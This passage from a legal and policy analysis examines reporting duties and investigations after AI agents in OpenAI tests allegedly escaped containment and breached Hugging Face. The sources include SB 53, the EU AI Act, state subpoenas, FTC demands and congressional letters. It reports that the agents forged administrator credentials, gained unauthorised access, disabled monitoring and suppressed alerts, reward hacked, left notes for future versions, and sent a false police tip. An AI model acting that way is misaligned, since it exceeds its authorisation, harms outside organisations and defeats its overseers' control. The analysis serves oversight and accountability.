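The provision on deception does not require an injury. Its exception for evaluations is also narrower than KQED suggests, because it covers only a test designed to make a model deceive its developer. A researcher who tests whether a model will disable its monitor when given the chance is running such a test. ExploitGym instead measures whether a model can exploit flaws in the software it is given as a target. KQED notes that OpenAI told the models to hack but did not tell them to leave the test environment. Some of the agents' misconduct in May also took place in ordinary training runs, which were not evaluations.

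OpenAI would have a better argument about the word "deceptive". The agents forged administrator credentials, which misled the company's computer systems, and the state could call that a deceptive technique against the company. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to get past obstacles, as any hacker does, and not to mislead its staff. They discussed their plans openly in written reasoning that the company could read. The technical report also says that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have identified the activity as unsafe.

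The two sides could also dispute whether the breach demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The state could quote OpenAI, which called the breach "unprecedented" in July and a "warning shot" in August. OpenAI could reply that a break-in at one company, by agents trying to cheat on a test, is far less serious than an attack that kills more than 50 people.

The law's stated purpose supports the broader reading. The legislature wrote in its opening findings that incident reports would help the government respond if models developed dangerous new abilities. An escape that injures nobody is useful evidence of such abilities before they cause harm. OpenAI therefore arguably had a duty to report under the deception provision, though this is far from certain, and a cautious company would have filed a report. SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot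 check whether OpenAI filed one. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

### The European duty

European rules address cyberattacks more directly. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines for the companies that have signed it, including OpenAI. For a serious cybersecurity breach, a signatory must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. It has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. It must then send updates at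 least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so under the code its first report would have been due by 25 July. The European duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The August 2027 date given in some accounts is the deadline for models that were already on the EU market before August 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after that. The European Commission could not fine a developer for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement.

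It is less clear whether the duty covered this breach. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the European rules may not apply to the research model that carried out most of it. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never put this one on the market.

The AI Office has a stronger case with GPT-5.6 Sol. The technical report describes one of the model's agents running code on a Hugging Face server and another copying part of a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI could still argue that the tested version, which lacked the usual safeguards, was not the product on sale. A developer that had not signed the code of practice could also argue that a break-in is not necessarily a serious incident, because the Act's own definition lists serious harm to property but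 does not mention cyberattacks.

### More incidents, and a federal order to report them

OpenAI kept searching its records after the August report and found more cases. Duball reports that OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September. It notified an organisation if a model had bypassed the organisation's security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed the organisation's website or service. OpenAI's models had also gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States. The Hugging Face incident remained the most severe case found, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. OpenAI's test for sending a notice was much broader than SB 53's definition of an incident, since it required neither injury nor deception.

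The next disclosures came from Anthropic. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that the company contacted the US State Department on 8 October about one of its test models, which had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the department's public website. The department had not processed any of them, and an official said the model had not hacked the department's systems. An Anthropic model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

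Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, months after the first application. Under a rule like California's, that delay would not count against it, because the reporting period would have started when it discovered them.

On 9 October the leaders of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called this "not optional" and a "critical national security obligation". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission.

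The announcement lacks most of the parts of a working legal duty. It does not define an incident or specify what a report must contain. The only deadline is "immediately", and it is unclear whether that means immediately after the incident or after its discovery. The officials told Anthropic to inform the affected organisations and the public, but did not name one office to receive every company's reports. Curi and colleagues also note that the announcement does not explain how the government would enforce the requirement or penalise a company that ignored it.

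The legal basis is also weak. The officials cited no statute or regulation, but referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. The memorandum was part of an accord that the White House had unveiled on 29 September along with an executive order. At the unveiling, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Duball describes the accord as nonbinding, and President Trump has called it "morally binding". A federal agency generally needs authority from Congress to impose a legal duty on a private company, and it can't get that authority from a press statement.

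A developer would still be unwise to ignore the announcement, though for now the mandate's force comes mainly from other actions the government might take. The government can investigate a company under existing laws, and five days after the announcement the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents about safety incidents. The Commerce Department had already shown in June that it could force Anthropic to withdraw models at short notice.

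The task force may still produce something firmer. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force, at its first official meeting on 15 October, gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, will build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

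That system could also change what companies must report to California. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own incident rules, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. The October announcement is too vague to qualify, but detailed written guidance might.

### How broad the trigger should be

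The simplest way to widen SB 53 would be to remove the injury requirement for loss of control. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, but this review doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident. The legislature would have to change that definition without a recommendation from the department. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the breach that he still thought the law was strong but that the work wasn't finished. KQED didn't report any specific amendment from him.

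A federal bill introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement would leave much the same gap. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, describes the bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. Developers would have to report events that caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage, both far below California's catastrophic thresholds. They would also have to report loss of control, or a model that hid its actions from monitoring, even if nobody was hurt. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion is broader than California's, which applies only to tests designed to produce the deception in question. The federal exclusion would probably cover the Hugging Face breach, which the bill's sponsors named as an example of the danger.

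Legislators have reason to keep reporting triggers narrow. OpenAI calls reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by unintended means, a common problem in training and testing. Most cases are simple shortcuts, such as looking up an answer on a public website. If a law required a report on each one, a small state office would receive far more reports than it could read and could miss a serious case. The federal plan has this weakness if "jailbreaks" means every prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, because users write such prompts all the time.

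Unauthorised access to another organisation's systems is much rarer than shortcuts in training. OpenAI's months of searching led to about 100 notices, some for lesser harms, and Anthropic searched its transcripts and found four serious cases from its cybersecurity tests. A government office could read that many reports. A reporting duty triggered by what the model did, even during a test and even if no one was hurt, would have covered the Hugging Face breach without covering every shortcut in training.

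It would not have covered the warnings in May and June, when the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems and reaching the internet without permission. Reporting those warnings might have prevented the breach. A law could require developers to report the number of such escapes every month or quarter, with a short description of the worst, and keep the urgent deadline for cases that affect outsiders. American rules on crashes involving automated driving already sort reports by severity similarly.

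Shorter deadlines also make first reports less reliable, as OpenAI's July post shows. The European code deals with this by accepting an early, incomplete report and then requiring updates. California could adopt this rule without changing its definition of an incident, and would then be entitled to the fuller account as well as the first.

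## Subpoenas from state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

SB 53 does not expressly empower California to demand the full assessment that a developer has summarized, and it may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Officials who wanted the company's internal records therefore turned to older, more general laws. Every state prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, enforces a similar federal rule. These laws let an authority demand documents before it decides whether to sue.

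### Why officials used consumer-protection law

A company deceives its customers if it makes a claim likely to mislead them about something that matters to their choices. To find out whether a safety claim was misleading, an investigator has to compare it with what the company knew and did. Test results, incident logs and staff warnings are evidence of this, so the investigator can demand them even though the law does not mention AI.

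The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleges that the company assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint contrasts these assurances with signs, in the weeks before the breach, that agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI itself disclosed several of those signs in August, but only internal messages are likely to show which managers knew about them while the company was giving its assurances.

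An official does not need proof of wrongdoing to start an investigation. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court accepted that an agency may investigate simply to satisfy itself that a company is obeying the law. State attorneys general had planned this use of their powers well before the breach. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by theinnovationattorney, reports that the attorneys general's national association published an analysis in February 2025 that identified consumer-protection, children's privacy and data-protection laws as the main existing tools for AI products.

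These laws do not easily cover the breach itself, because its direct victim was another company and most of the agents ran on a model that no customer had bought. Alabama is treating poor safety as a possible violation in its own right. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) said that the state would examine whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" had broken the state's consumer laws. Under the federal test, which many states follow, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. It would be harder to show that an experiment inside a laboratory met this test than to show that a public statement was untrue. California added a claim of public nuisance, which concerns harm to the public at large and does not require anyone to have bought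 the product.

### The sequence of demands

| Date | Issuer | Form and recipient | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2025 | FTC | Study orders to seven companies | Effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers |
| 12 June 2026 | 42 states, led by New York | Subpoena to OpenAI | Advertising, user engagement, personal data, minors and seniors |
| 3 August 2026 | 15 states, led by Iowa | Letter to OpenAI | Keeping records of the breach, halting the tests |
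| 20 August 2026 | Alabama | Subpoena to OpenAI | The breach, other incidents, staff concerns |
| End of September 2026 | California | Subpoena to OpenAI | Incidents and model security |
| 14 October 2026 | FTC | Civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | Safety incidents, safeguards, marketing, privacy |
| 16 November 2026 | California | Lawsuit against OpenAI | Public safety claims, testing without adequate safeguards |

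The June subpoena was about ChatGPT's effects on its users. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) lists sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, among the subpoena's subjects. Developers study this tendency, so even a subpoena about advertising and engagement could make them hand over unpublished safety research. The same coalition had written to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI in December 2025, urging them to protect vulnerable users. OpenAI said it was cooperating "constructively" with the new investigation.

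In a multistate investigation, one attorney general takes the lead and serves a single subpoena, and the member states share the evidence. This spares the company 42 separate negotiations. A state with few technical staff also gets records it could not have obtained or analysed alone. OpenAI had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public about a week before the June subpoena, and Harvey notes that a company must disclose an investigation of this size to prospective investors.

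Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June without waiting for the coalition. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General accused them of "suppressing internal safety warnings". This is an accusation of suppressing research in the broad sense, but the public cannot yet judge the evidence for it. In the complaint, the Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and alleges everything else "upon information and belief", a routine legal phrase for facts that a party believes but cannot yet swear to at first hand. The phrase does not prove that Florida had no internal documents.

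The August letter prepared for later demands about the breach. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), the 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data. The Next Web reports that they also warned of "spoliation sanctions", which are penalties a court can impose for destroying evidence, such as letting a jury assume that the missing material was unfavourable to the company. The letter could not force OpenAI to hand anything over, but it made any later deletion much harder to excuse. This matters when the evidence consists of agent transcripts, which a company might otherwise routinely delete to save storage.

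### What Alabama ordered OpenAI to produce

Alabama followed the letter with an enforceable subpoena to OpenAI seventeen days later. Six of its 16 requests repeat the letter's wording almost exactly, according to The Next Web. The subpoena, signed by the attorney general's chief counsel, Katherine Robertson, cites only section 8-19-9 of the Code of Alabama as its legal authority. That section is part of the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. OpenAI had 25 days to respond, until 14 September.

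Much of the requests' breadth comes from their definitions. "OpenAI" includes six named entities, among them the non-profit foundation, and all their employees, board members and affiliates. The "July 2026 Intrusion" includes every event described in OpenAI's blog post as it stood on 6 August, or in Hugging Face's technical timeline as it stood on 19 August, so the scope does not change if either company edits its page. It also includes any other incident in July in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a computer, account or service, so OpenAI could not limit its answer to events it had already described.

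A document "relates to" a subject if it is relevant in any way, even as background. So a request for all documents relating to the breach, read literally, covers nearly every message anyone at OpenAI wrote about it, along with the agents' transcripts.

The 16 requests cover four subjects:

- **The July breach (requests 1 to 7 and 10).** Alabama wanted the names of the staff involved, the systems the agents used, how OpenAI found out, the safety measures around the test, everything about the unreleased model, and evidence of anyone's losses.
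- **Staff concerns (8 and 9).** Alabama wanted the names of those who had raised concerns, and the related documents.
- **Other incidents (11, 12, 13 and 15).** These covered models that used exposed credentials, entered systems without permission or left notes for future versions of themselves.
- **Testing policy (14 and 16).** Alabama asked for OpenAI's rules and oversight for evaluations, any concerns that these were missing, and all materials on current or past tests of advanced hacking, including ExploitGym.

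The eight requests about staff concerns, other incidents and testing policy have no start date. This helped because on 20 August OpenAI had not yet disclosed its agents' misconduct in May, which a request limited to July could have missed. Request 12 covers any unauthorised access by an OpenAI model to any computer system. The subpoena also requires OpenAI to add new material as it finds it, so the same request would cover records of incidents that OpenAI discovered after the deadline.

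A request this broad covers too much material. OpenAI trains and tests models to hack, so its files must contain an enormous number of transcripts of agents trying to break into systems. Deciding which attempts were "unauthorized" could take months, and Alabama's consumer lawyers would receive more than they could read. It is probably best to regard such a request as an opening position. It secures the state's claim to everything before the two sides negotiate what the company will actually search.

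#### The request for names

Request 8 is hard to defend as written. It covers "any concern or complaint" about "any model testing", at any time, and "identify" means giving each person's name, home or business address, telephone number and email address. Raising such concerns is an ordinary part of many people's jobs at an AI developer. Investigators need to find someone like an engineer who warned managers that the sandbox would fail, but a literal answer would also list a tester who once reported a faulty setting.

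The list would also be sensitive. The August letter had asked OpenAI not to punish staff for protected whistleblowing, and The Next Web argues that the letter and the subpoena work together. But a promise not to retaliate does not limit who may read the names, and the subpoena does not commit to keeping them confidential. The state could probably have found the most useful witnesses, with far less exposure for staff, by asking only for concerns about the containment of hacking tests raised in the year before the breach. OpenAI could have supplied job titles first, and names once the state had decided whom to interview.

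Even that would have given limited protection, because of the technical instructions. For each file, the Alabama Attorney General's Office required data showing the author, sender and recipients, when the file was created and last changed, and who last changed it. These details would identify many of the people who raised concerns. They would also help an investigator who suspects that someone weakened a risk assessment before it was final, since they can show who edited a draft and whether the edit came before or after a meeting with management.

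#### Withheld documents and the sworn statement

OpenAI had to log each document it withheld or redacted as privileged, listing its type, date, subject, author, recipients, anyone who helped prepare it, and the basis for the privilege claim. A state lawyer can use the log to challenge a doubtful claim without seeing the document. The instructions allow no other redactions, so OpenAI could not black out a passage merely because it contained a trade secret.

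The person who compiled the answer must also swear that they made a "diligent, complete, and comprehensive search" and that nobody altered or concealed anything. The affidavit must come with a list of the people who prepared the answer and those who could testify that it was complete. If a relevant document later turned up from another source, the state would know whom to ask why it was missing.

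### What OpenAI handed over

When Alabama announced the subpoena in late August, OpenAI said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would share a technical report with the relevant authorities before publishing its findings. The published report contained some of the information Alabama had requested, but it was OpenAI's own account and did not include the underlying messages.

According to Knowles, Robertson said on CBS News on 16 September, two days after the deadline, that OpenAI had been in contact, and that Alabama wanted to know what had happened and how the company would fix it before deciding on further legal action. Robertson was the Republican nominee for attorney general at the time, which gave a political reason to be seen pressing a large technology company. It is not publicly known which documents OpenAI gave Alabama, or whether it formally objected to any request.

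California's dispute with OpenAI is better documented. The state opened its investigation in September, and Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the subpoena on 1 October, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an inquiry into incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models, and a broader effort to monitor whether the industry complies with California law. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after announcing the subpoena.

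The lawsuit seems to rely little on documents obtained by subpoena. In the introduction to the complaint, the state's lawyers write that OpenAI had answered their subpoenas with public information, its blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described selected incidents in general terms. By their account, the state had received no internal risk assessments or messages between staff.

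The investigation did produce one important fact. The lawyers write that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. They do not say in the introduction whether OpenAI admitted this in a written answer to a subpoena or in some other way, or what it counted as a loss of control. The 80 cases might therefore range from another attack like the one on Hugging Face to an agent briefly opening a website it should not have reached. Bonta nevertheless told reporters that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents", according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*.

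Much of the other evidence is OpenAI's own published work. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cited two of the company's disclosures from the preceding weeks. OpenAI reported in one that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. It found in the other, a research report, that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

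The complaint also shows the limits of a case built from public accounts. It says that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's August report says an alert from the company's own network came first. Dated alerts and messages could settle the order of events, and Alabama had asked for them in request 4.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would keep sharing information with it. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company can publish a great deal about incidents it chooses and still refuse to give an investigator the complete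 list, as California alleges.

California is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the conduct. The first page of the complaint lists two laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute. It does not list SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law also covers conduct that other laws prohibit. The lawsuit also gives the state a new way to obtain the records. During discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, its lawyers can demand documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision, and the judge can penalise a party that withholds evidence.

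### The FTC's study orders and civil investigative demands

The FTC has two tools for obtaining a company's internal research. The first, section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, lets it order companies to file special reports that answer specific questions, under oath if it chooses. It does not have to suspect the companies of breaking the law. The FTC usually uses the reports to publish a study of an industry, but it can also use what it learns to open a case.

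In September 2025 the FTC sent study orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies measured, tested and monitored harm to children and teenagers, before and after release. It also asked how they made money from engagement and what they told parents about the risks. Because every recipient answers the same questions, such orders are a good way to compare companies without singling one out.

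The same method would suit internal risk assessments of frontier models. Under the federal Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs White House clearance to ask ten or more companies identical questions, so the FTC often sends its orders to nine or fewer. This limit restricts studies of industries with hundreds of firms, but fewer than ten companies train the most capable American models. The FTC could send all of them the same questions without clearance.

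Study orders are slow, however. The FTC sent them to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its staff report until September 2024. A report on frontier models that took as long would describe systems their developers had already replaced.

The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand when it suspects a violation. The demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply, and it can require documents, written answers and testimony. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the demands sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October ran to more than 50 pages each. The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. This combination fits a deception case, because the FTC could compare the companies' marketing promises with the record of what happened in the incident files.

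Curi's source also expected the FTC to make senior executives testify and later to send demands to outside AI organisations. Curi does not name these organisations, but third parties can be useful to investigators because they hold copies that the developer does not control. METR, for instance, has received unpublished material from Anthropic. An investigator could compare what a developer gave its evaluator with what it gave the government.

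An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands, and the wider investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). OpenAI said that safety remained a top priority and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, found no statement from Anthropic in the press reports.

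Of the demands made since June, these were the first to reach Anthropic. They had a firmer legal basis than the White House task force's disclosure order, because the FTC can take a refusal to court. But the FTC's investigation must concern unfair or deceptive practices, so it cannot serve as a general reporting system for dangerous AI.

### From service to a court order

A company that receives a demand must first preserve the relevant records. Its lawyers issue a "litigation hold", an instruction to keep those records, and its engineers suspend the automatic deletion of messages and logs. For an AI developer, the records include agent transcripts and may include old versions of models if an investigator is likely to want to repeat a test.

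The recipient then negotiates the scope of the demand with the investigators. The FTC's rules require the recipient to meet the agency's staff within 14 days of receiving a civil investigative demand, unless the staff agree to a later date. The lawyers discuss whose files the company will search, for what period and with which search terms. A request for "all documents" may become a search of 20 people's email over eight months. The scope they agree on depends heavily on the investigators' technical knowledge. For example, investigators who do not know that a company keeps its monitoring alerts in a separate database may agree to a search that leaves it out.

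A company that cannot reach agreement may ask for the demand to be narrowed or cancelled. At the FTC, it must file a petition within 20 days of service, or sooner if the documents are due earlier, and the commissioners decide the petition. For demands served on 14 October, this period would have ended on 3 November unless the staff extended it. The petition normally becomes public, so the company has a reason to settle the matter quietly. A company that receives a state subpoena can usually ask a court to limit it, or can send written objections and wait for the state to act.

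Companies then send documents in batches, which lawyers call rolling production. Alabama's instructions provide for this by requiring OpenAI to number each "wave". Companies tend to send public or easily found documents first, and messages that need a lawyer's review later. Large productions often take longer than seven weeks, so California's description of what it received is consistent with both an early stage of production and obstruction. The allegation that OpenAI refused to give details of every known incident is more serious, because OpenAI had been compiling such cases for its own review and could probably have supplied at least a provisional list quickly.

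If the authority thinks the production is incomplete, it usually writes to the company identifying the gaps. It may also question the person who ran the search. Its last resort is to ask a court to enforce the demand. Alabama's subpoena states no penalty for missing the deadline, and a company that ignores a civil investigative demand does not owe an automatic fine. A judge first has to order the company to comply, after hearing any objections to the demand's scope or legal basis. The company is in contempt only if it disobeys that order, and the court can then fine it until it complies. Study orders are somewhat stricter, because a company that still hasn't filed its report 30 days after a notice of default owes a penalty for each further day, though the sum is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

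These steps help a company that wants to delay. An enforcement dispute can last for months, and a frontier developer may release several models before it ends. The authority's main advantages are publicity and the threat of a larger case. Robertson and Bonta both used publicity while still waiting for documents.

Many investigations end in a settlement. The FTC's settlements in privacy and data-security cases commonly last 20 years and require the company to file compliance reports and pay for regular assessments by an outside expert. A similar settlement with OpenAI or Anthropic could give the government continuing access to information that no federal statute now requires either company to submit.

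## Demands from the US Congress

A congressional committee can demand a company's internal records on any subject on which Congress could legislate, even if it doesn't suspect the company of breaking the law. A state attorney general has to connect the records to a possible deception or nuisance. But congressional demands are harder to enforce, because only a committee or a full chamber can compel an answer, and the majority party controls both. Most of the letters that AI companies received from Congress in 2026 came from members of the minority, who could not compel answers on their own.

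### From a letter to a contempt charge

Any member of Congress can write to a company, but the company can ignore the letter. In a typical example, 35 House members wrote to OpenAI and Google DeepMind in June about users who had consulted chatbots before shootings and suicides (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2026). They gave the companies two weeks to answer four questions, including what safeguards the companies had tested before releasing products to minors. The members could not enforce the deadline. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that minority members cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena.

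A request from a committee's chair is also voluntary, but a subpoena may follow. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing on conflicts of interest among its directors and officers, and for all related documents since 2015. The chair, James Comer, gave the company two weeks and cited a House rule that lets the committee investigate "any matter" at "any time". Reed Smith's *Congressional oversight is becoming a boardroom issue*, a law firm's guide for companies, lists informal contact from staff and letters about preserving records among the usual first steps of an inquiry.

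House committees and subcommittees can vote to issue subpoenas, and most committees have delegated that power to their chairs. Senate committees set their own subpoena procedures, and many require the chair to get either a majority vote or the agreement of the ranking member, the minority party's most senior member on the committee.

If a company defies a subpoena, the committee needs the full House or Senate to enforce it. The chamber can vote to refer the person who refused for criminal prosecution. Contempt of Congress is a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in jail, but federal prosecutors decide in practice whether to bring the case, so an administration that sides with the company can block it. The chamber can instead ask a federal court to order compliance. Each chamber can also arrest and detain someone itself, though neither has done so since the 1930s.

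The Senate used a civil lawsuit to get documents from Backpage, a classified-advertising website that investigators suspected of helping sex traffickers. A subcommittee subpoenaed its chief executive in October 2015, but he refused to hand over the documents. The Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to sue, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. The subcommittee's final report, published in January 2017, used internal records obtained through the subpoena to show that Backpage had deleted words suggesting crimes from advertisements before publishing them. Even with a unanimous Senate vote, the court order came ten months after the subpoena, and OpenAI released several models in less time than that in 2026.

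### What the courts allow Congress to ask

The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, but in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) the Supreme Court held that Congress can compel testimony because it cannot legislate well without information. The Senate was investigating a former attorney general, whose brother refused to appear. The Court presumed that the senators wanted the information for legislation, since Congress could have passed a law on the subject.

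*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limited Congress's power to compel testimony. A union organiser had refused to tell a House committee which of his former associates had been Communists. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to the subject of its inquiry, and it said that Congress has no power to expose people for the sake of exposure. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a dispute over the president's financial records, the Court added special tests for subpoenas seeking a president's papers and repeated that Congress may not use a subpoena to enforce the law, which is the job of prosecutors and courts.

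Congress could plainly regulate frontier AI, so an inquiry into it easily passes the main test. A company would have a better chance of disputing a particular committee's authority over the subject. For example, Senator Josh Hawley opened the Senate's investigation of OpenAI as chair of a subcommittee on disaster management. Questions about what would happen if AI agents attacked banks or utilities fall well within that role, but OpenAI could more easily contest a demand for everything about how it trains its models.

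These defences are risky to use. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, so a company usually cannot ask a judge to cancel a committee's subpoena, as it could with a state's. It has to refuse to comply and raise its objections later, when its executives may already face a contempt charge.

Committees also claim the right to accept or reject lawyer-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, case by case. They base this claim on the fact that judges developed the privilege for court cases and that the Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules. The Supreme Court remarked in *Mazars* that people who receive congressional subpoenas keep the privilege, but that remark did not decide the case, and committees still assert their view. OpenAI could therefore have to fight a Senate committee over a memo its lawyers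 wrote about the Hugging Face breach, even if the privilege protected that memo from Alabama. In practice, committees and subpoena recipients usually negotiate.

### The letters to AI companies

Members of Congress asked for incident records before the breach. In a letter to OpenAI that set a response deadline of 15 October 2025, Senator Cassidy asked whether the company had procedures to identify and track "adverse events", a medical term for harm that follows a treatment. Two days after parents testified at a hearing, Hawley, who was leading a Judiciary subcommittee inquiry, demanded documents about ChatGPT's risks to children, Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025).

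In December 2025, Senators Brian Schatz and Katie Britt led letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Character.AI and Luka, the maker of a companion chatbot. The senators asked the companies to commit to timely, consistent disclosures about new models and to long-term research on how chatbots affect users' emotional wellbeing. The request for research was unusual, because in most congressional letters, members ask only for information a company already has. The announcement from Britt's office gives no deadline.

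After July 2026 the requests became more detailed.

| Date | Sender | Request | Deadline | Known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Four senators from both parties | Commitments from eight companies on disclosure and research | None announced | None known |
| 31 July 2026 | Chair and ranking member of a House cybersecurity subcommittee | A briefing from OpenAI | None | None known |
| 10 August 2026 | 29 House Democrats | 23 questions to OpenAI, public release of logs | 24 August | A partial reply on 31 August, without logs |
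| 9 September 2026 | Hawley, as a subcommittee chair | 16 questions to OpenAI, internal documents | 1 October | A statement to the press |
| 9 September 2026 | Senator Richard Blumenthal | Seven questions to OpenAI | 24 September | None known |
| 29 October 2026 | 20 House Democrats | 11 sets of questions to OpenAI | 13 November | None known |

A Republican chair and a Democratic ranking member made the July request (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). A committee can use its formal powers more easily when both parties want the answer.

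#### OpenAI's reply to the House Democrats

Representative Greg Casar of Texas led the August letter, which the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published in full. He and his colleagues asked whether anyone had warned OpenAI that such an incident might happen, and how the company had classified the models' dangers under its own safety framework. They also asked how often in the past year a model used inside the company had exceeded its permissions, and how many of those events OpenAI had reported to a government. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on their rogue AI*, counted 22 signatures on a similar letter to Anthropic.

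OpenAI answered a week late. According to Casar (2026), it referred the members to a conference talk, its published report and outside investigations. In a footnote, it acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities" in May and June but did not describe or count them. It also did not name any government agency that it had told about the breach. Casar called the reply "insufficient" and set a new deadline of 15 September. His office said in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that Anthropic had also withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of the questions.

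OpenAI had a reasonable argument against releasing the logs to everyone, as the members wanted, because records of a successful break-in can contain stolen credentials and methods that other attackers could copy. That would not justify refusing to provide a count of the incidents. Casar had asked for nearly the same count that OpenAI later gave California under subpoena, which was more than 80 losses of control.

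#### Hawley and Blumenthal

Hawley's investigation was a more serious threat to OpenAI than Casar's letter because a majority-party chair led it. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley wanted detailed internal communications and the reasoning behind executives' decisions. He called it "reckless" to continue testing after staff knew that agents were misbehaving. Stanciuc notes that the evidence for this charge came from OpenAI's own published timeline. According to Curi, Hawley also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report.

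An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The public does not know what OpenAI gave Hawley by 1 October, or whether he has sought a subpoena.

In a letter, Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026). He asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 posts by agents, which researchers had found on an abandoned German website. He also asked whether managers had rejected any recommendations from the company's board-level safety committee. This is a good way to look for suppressed research, since a rejected recommendation usually leaves a written record.

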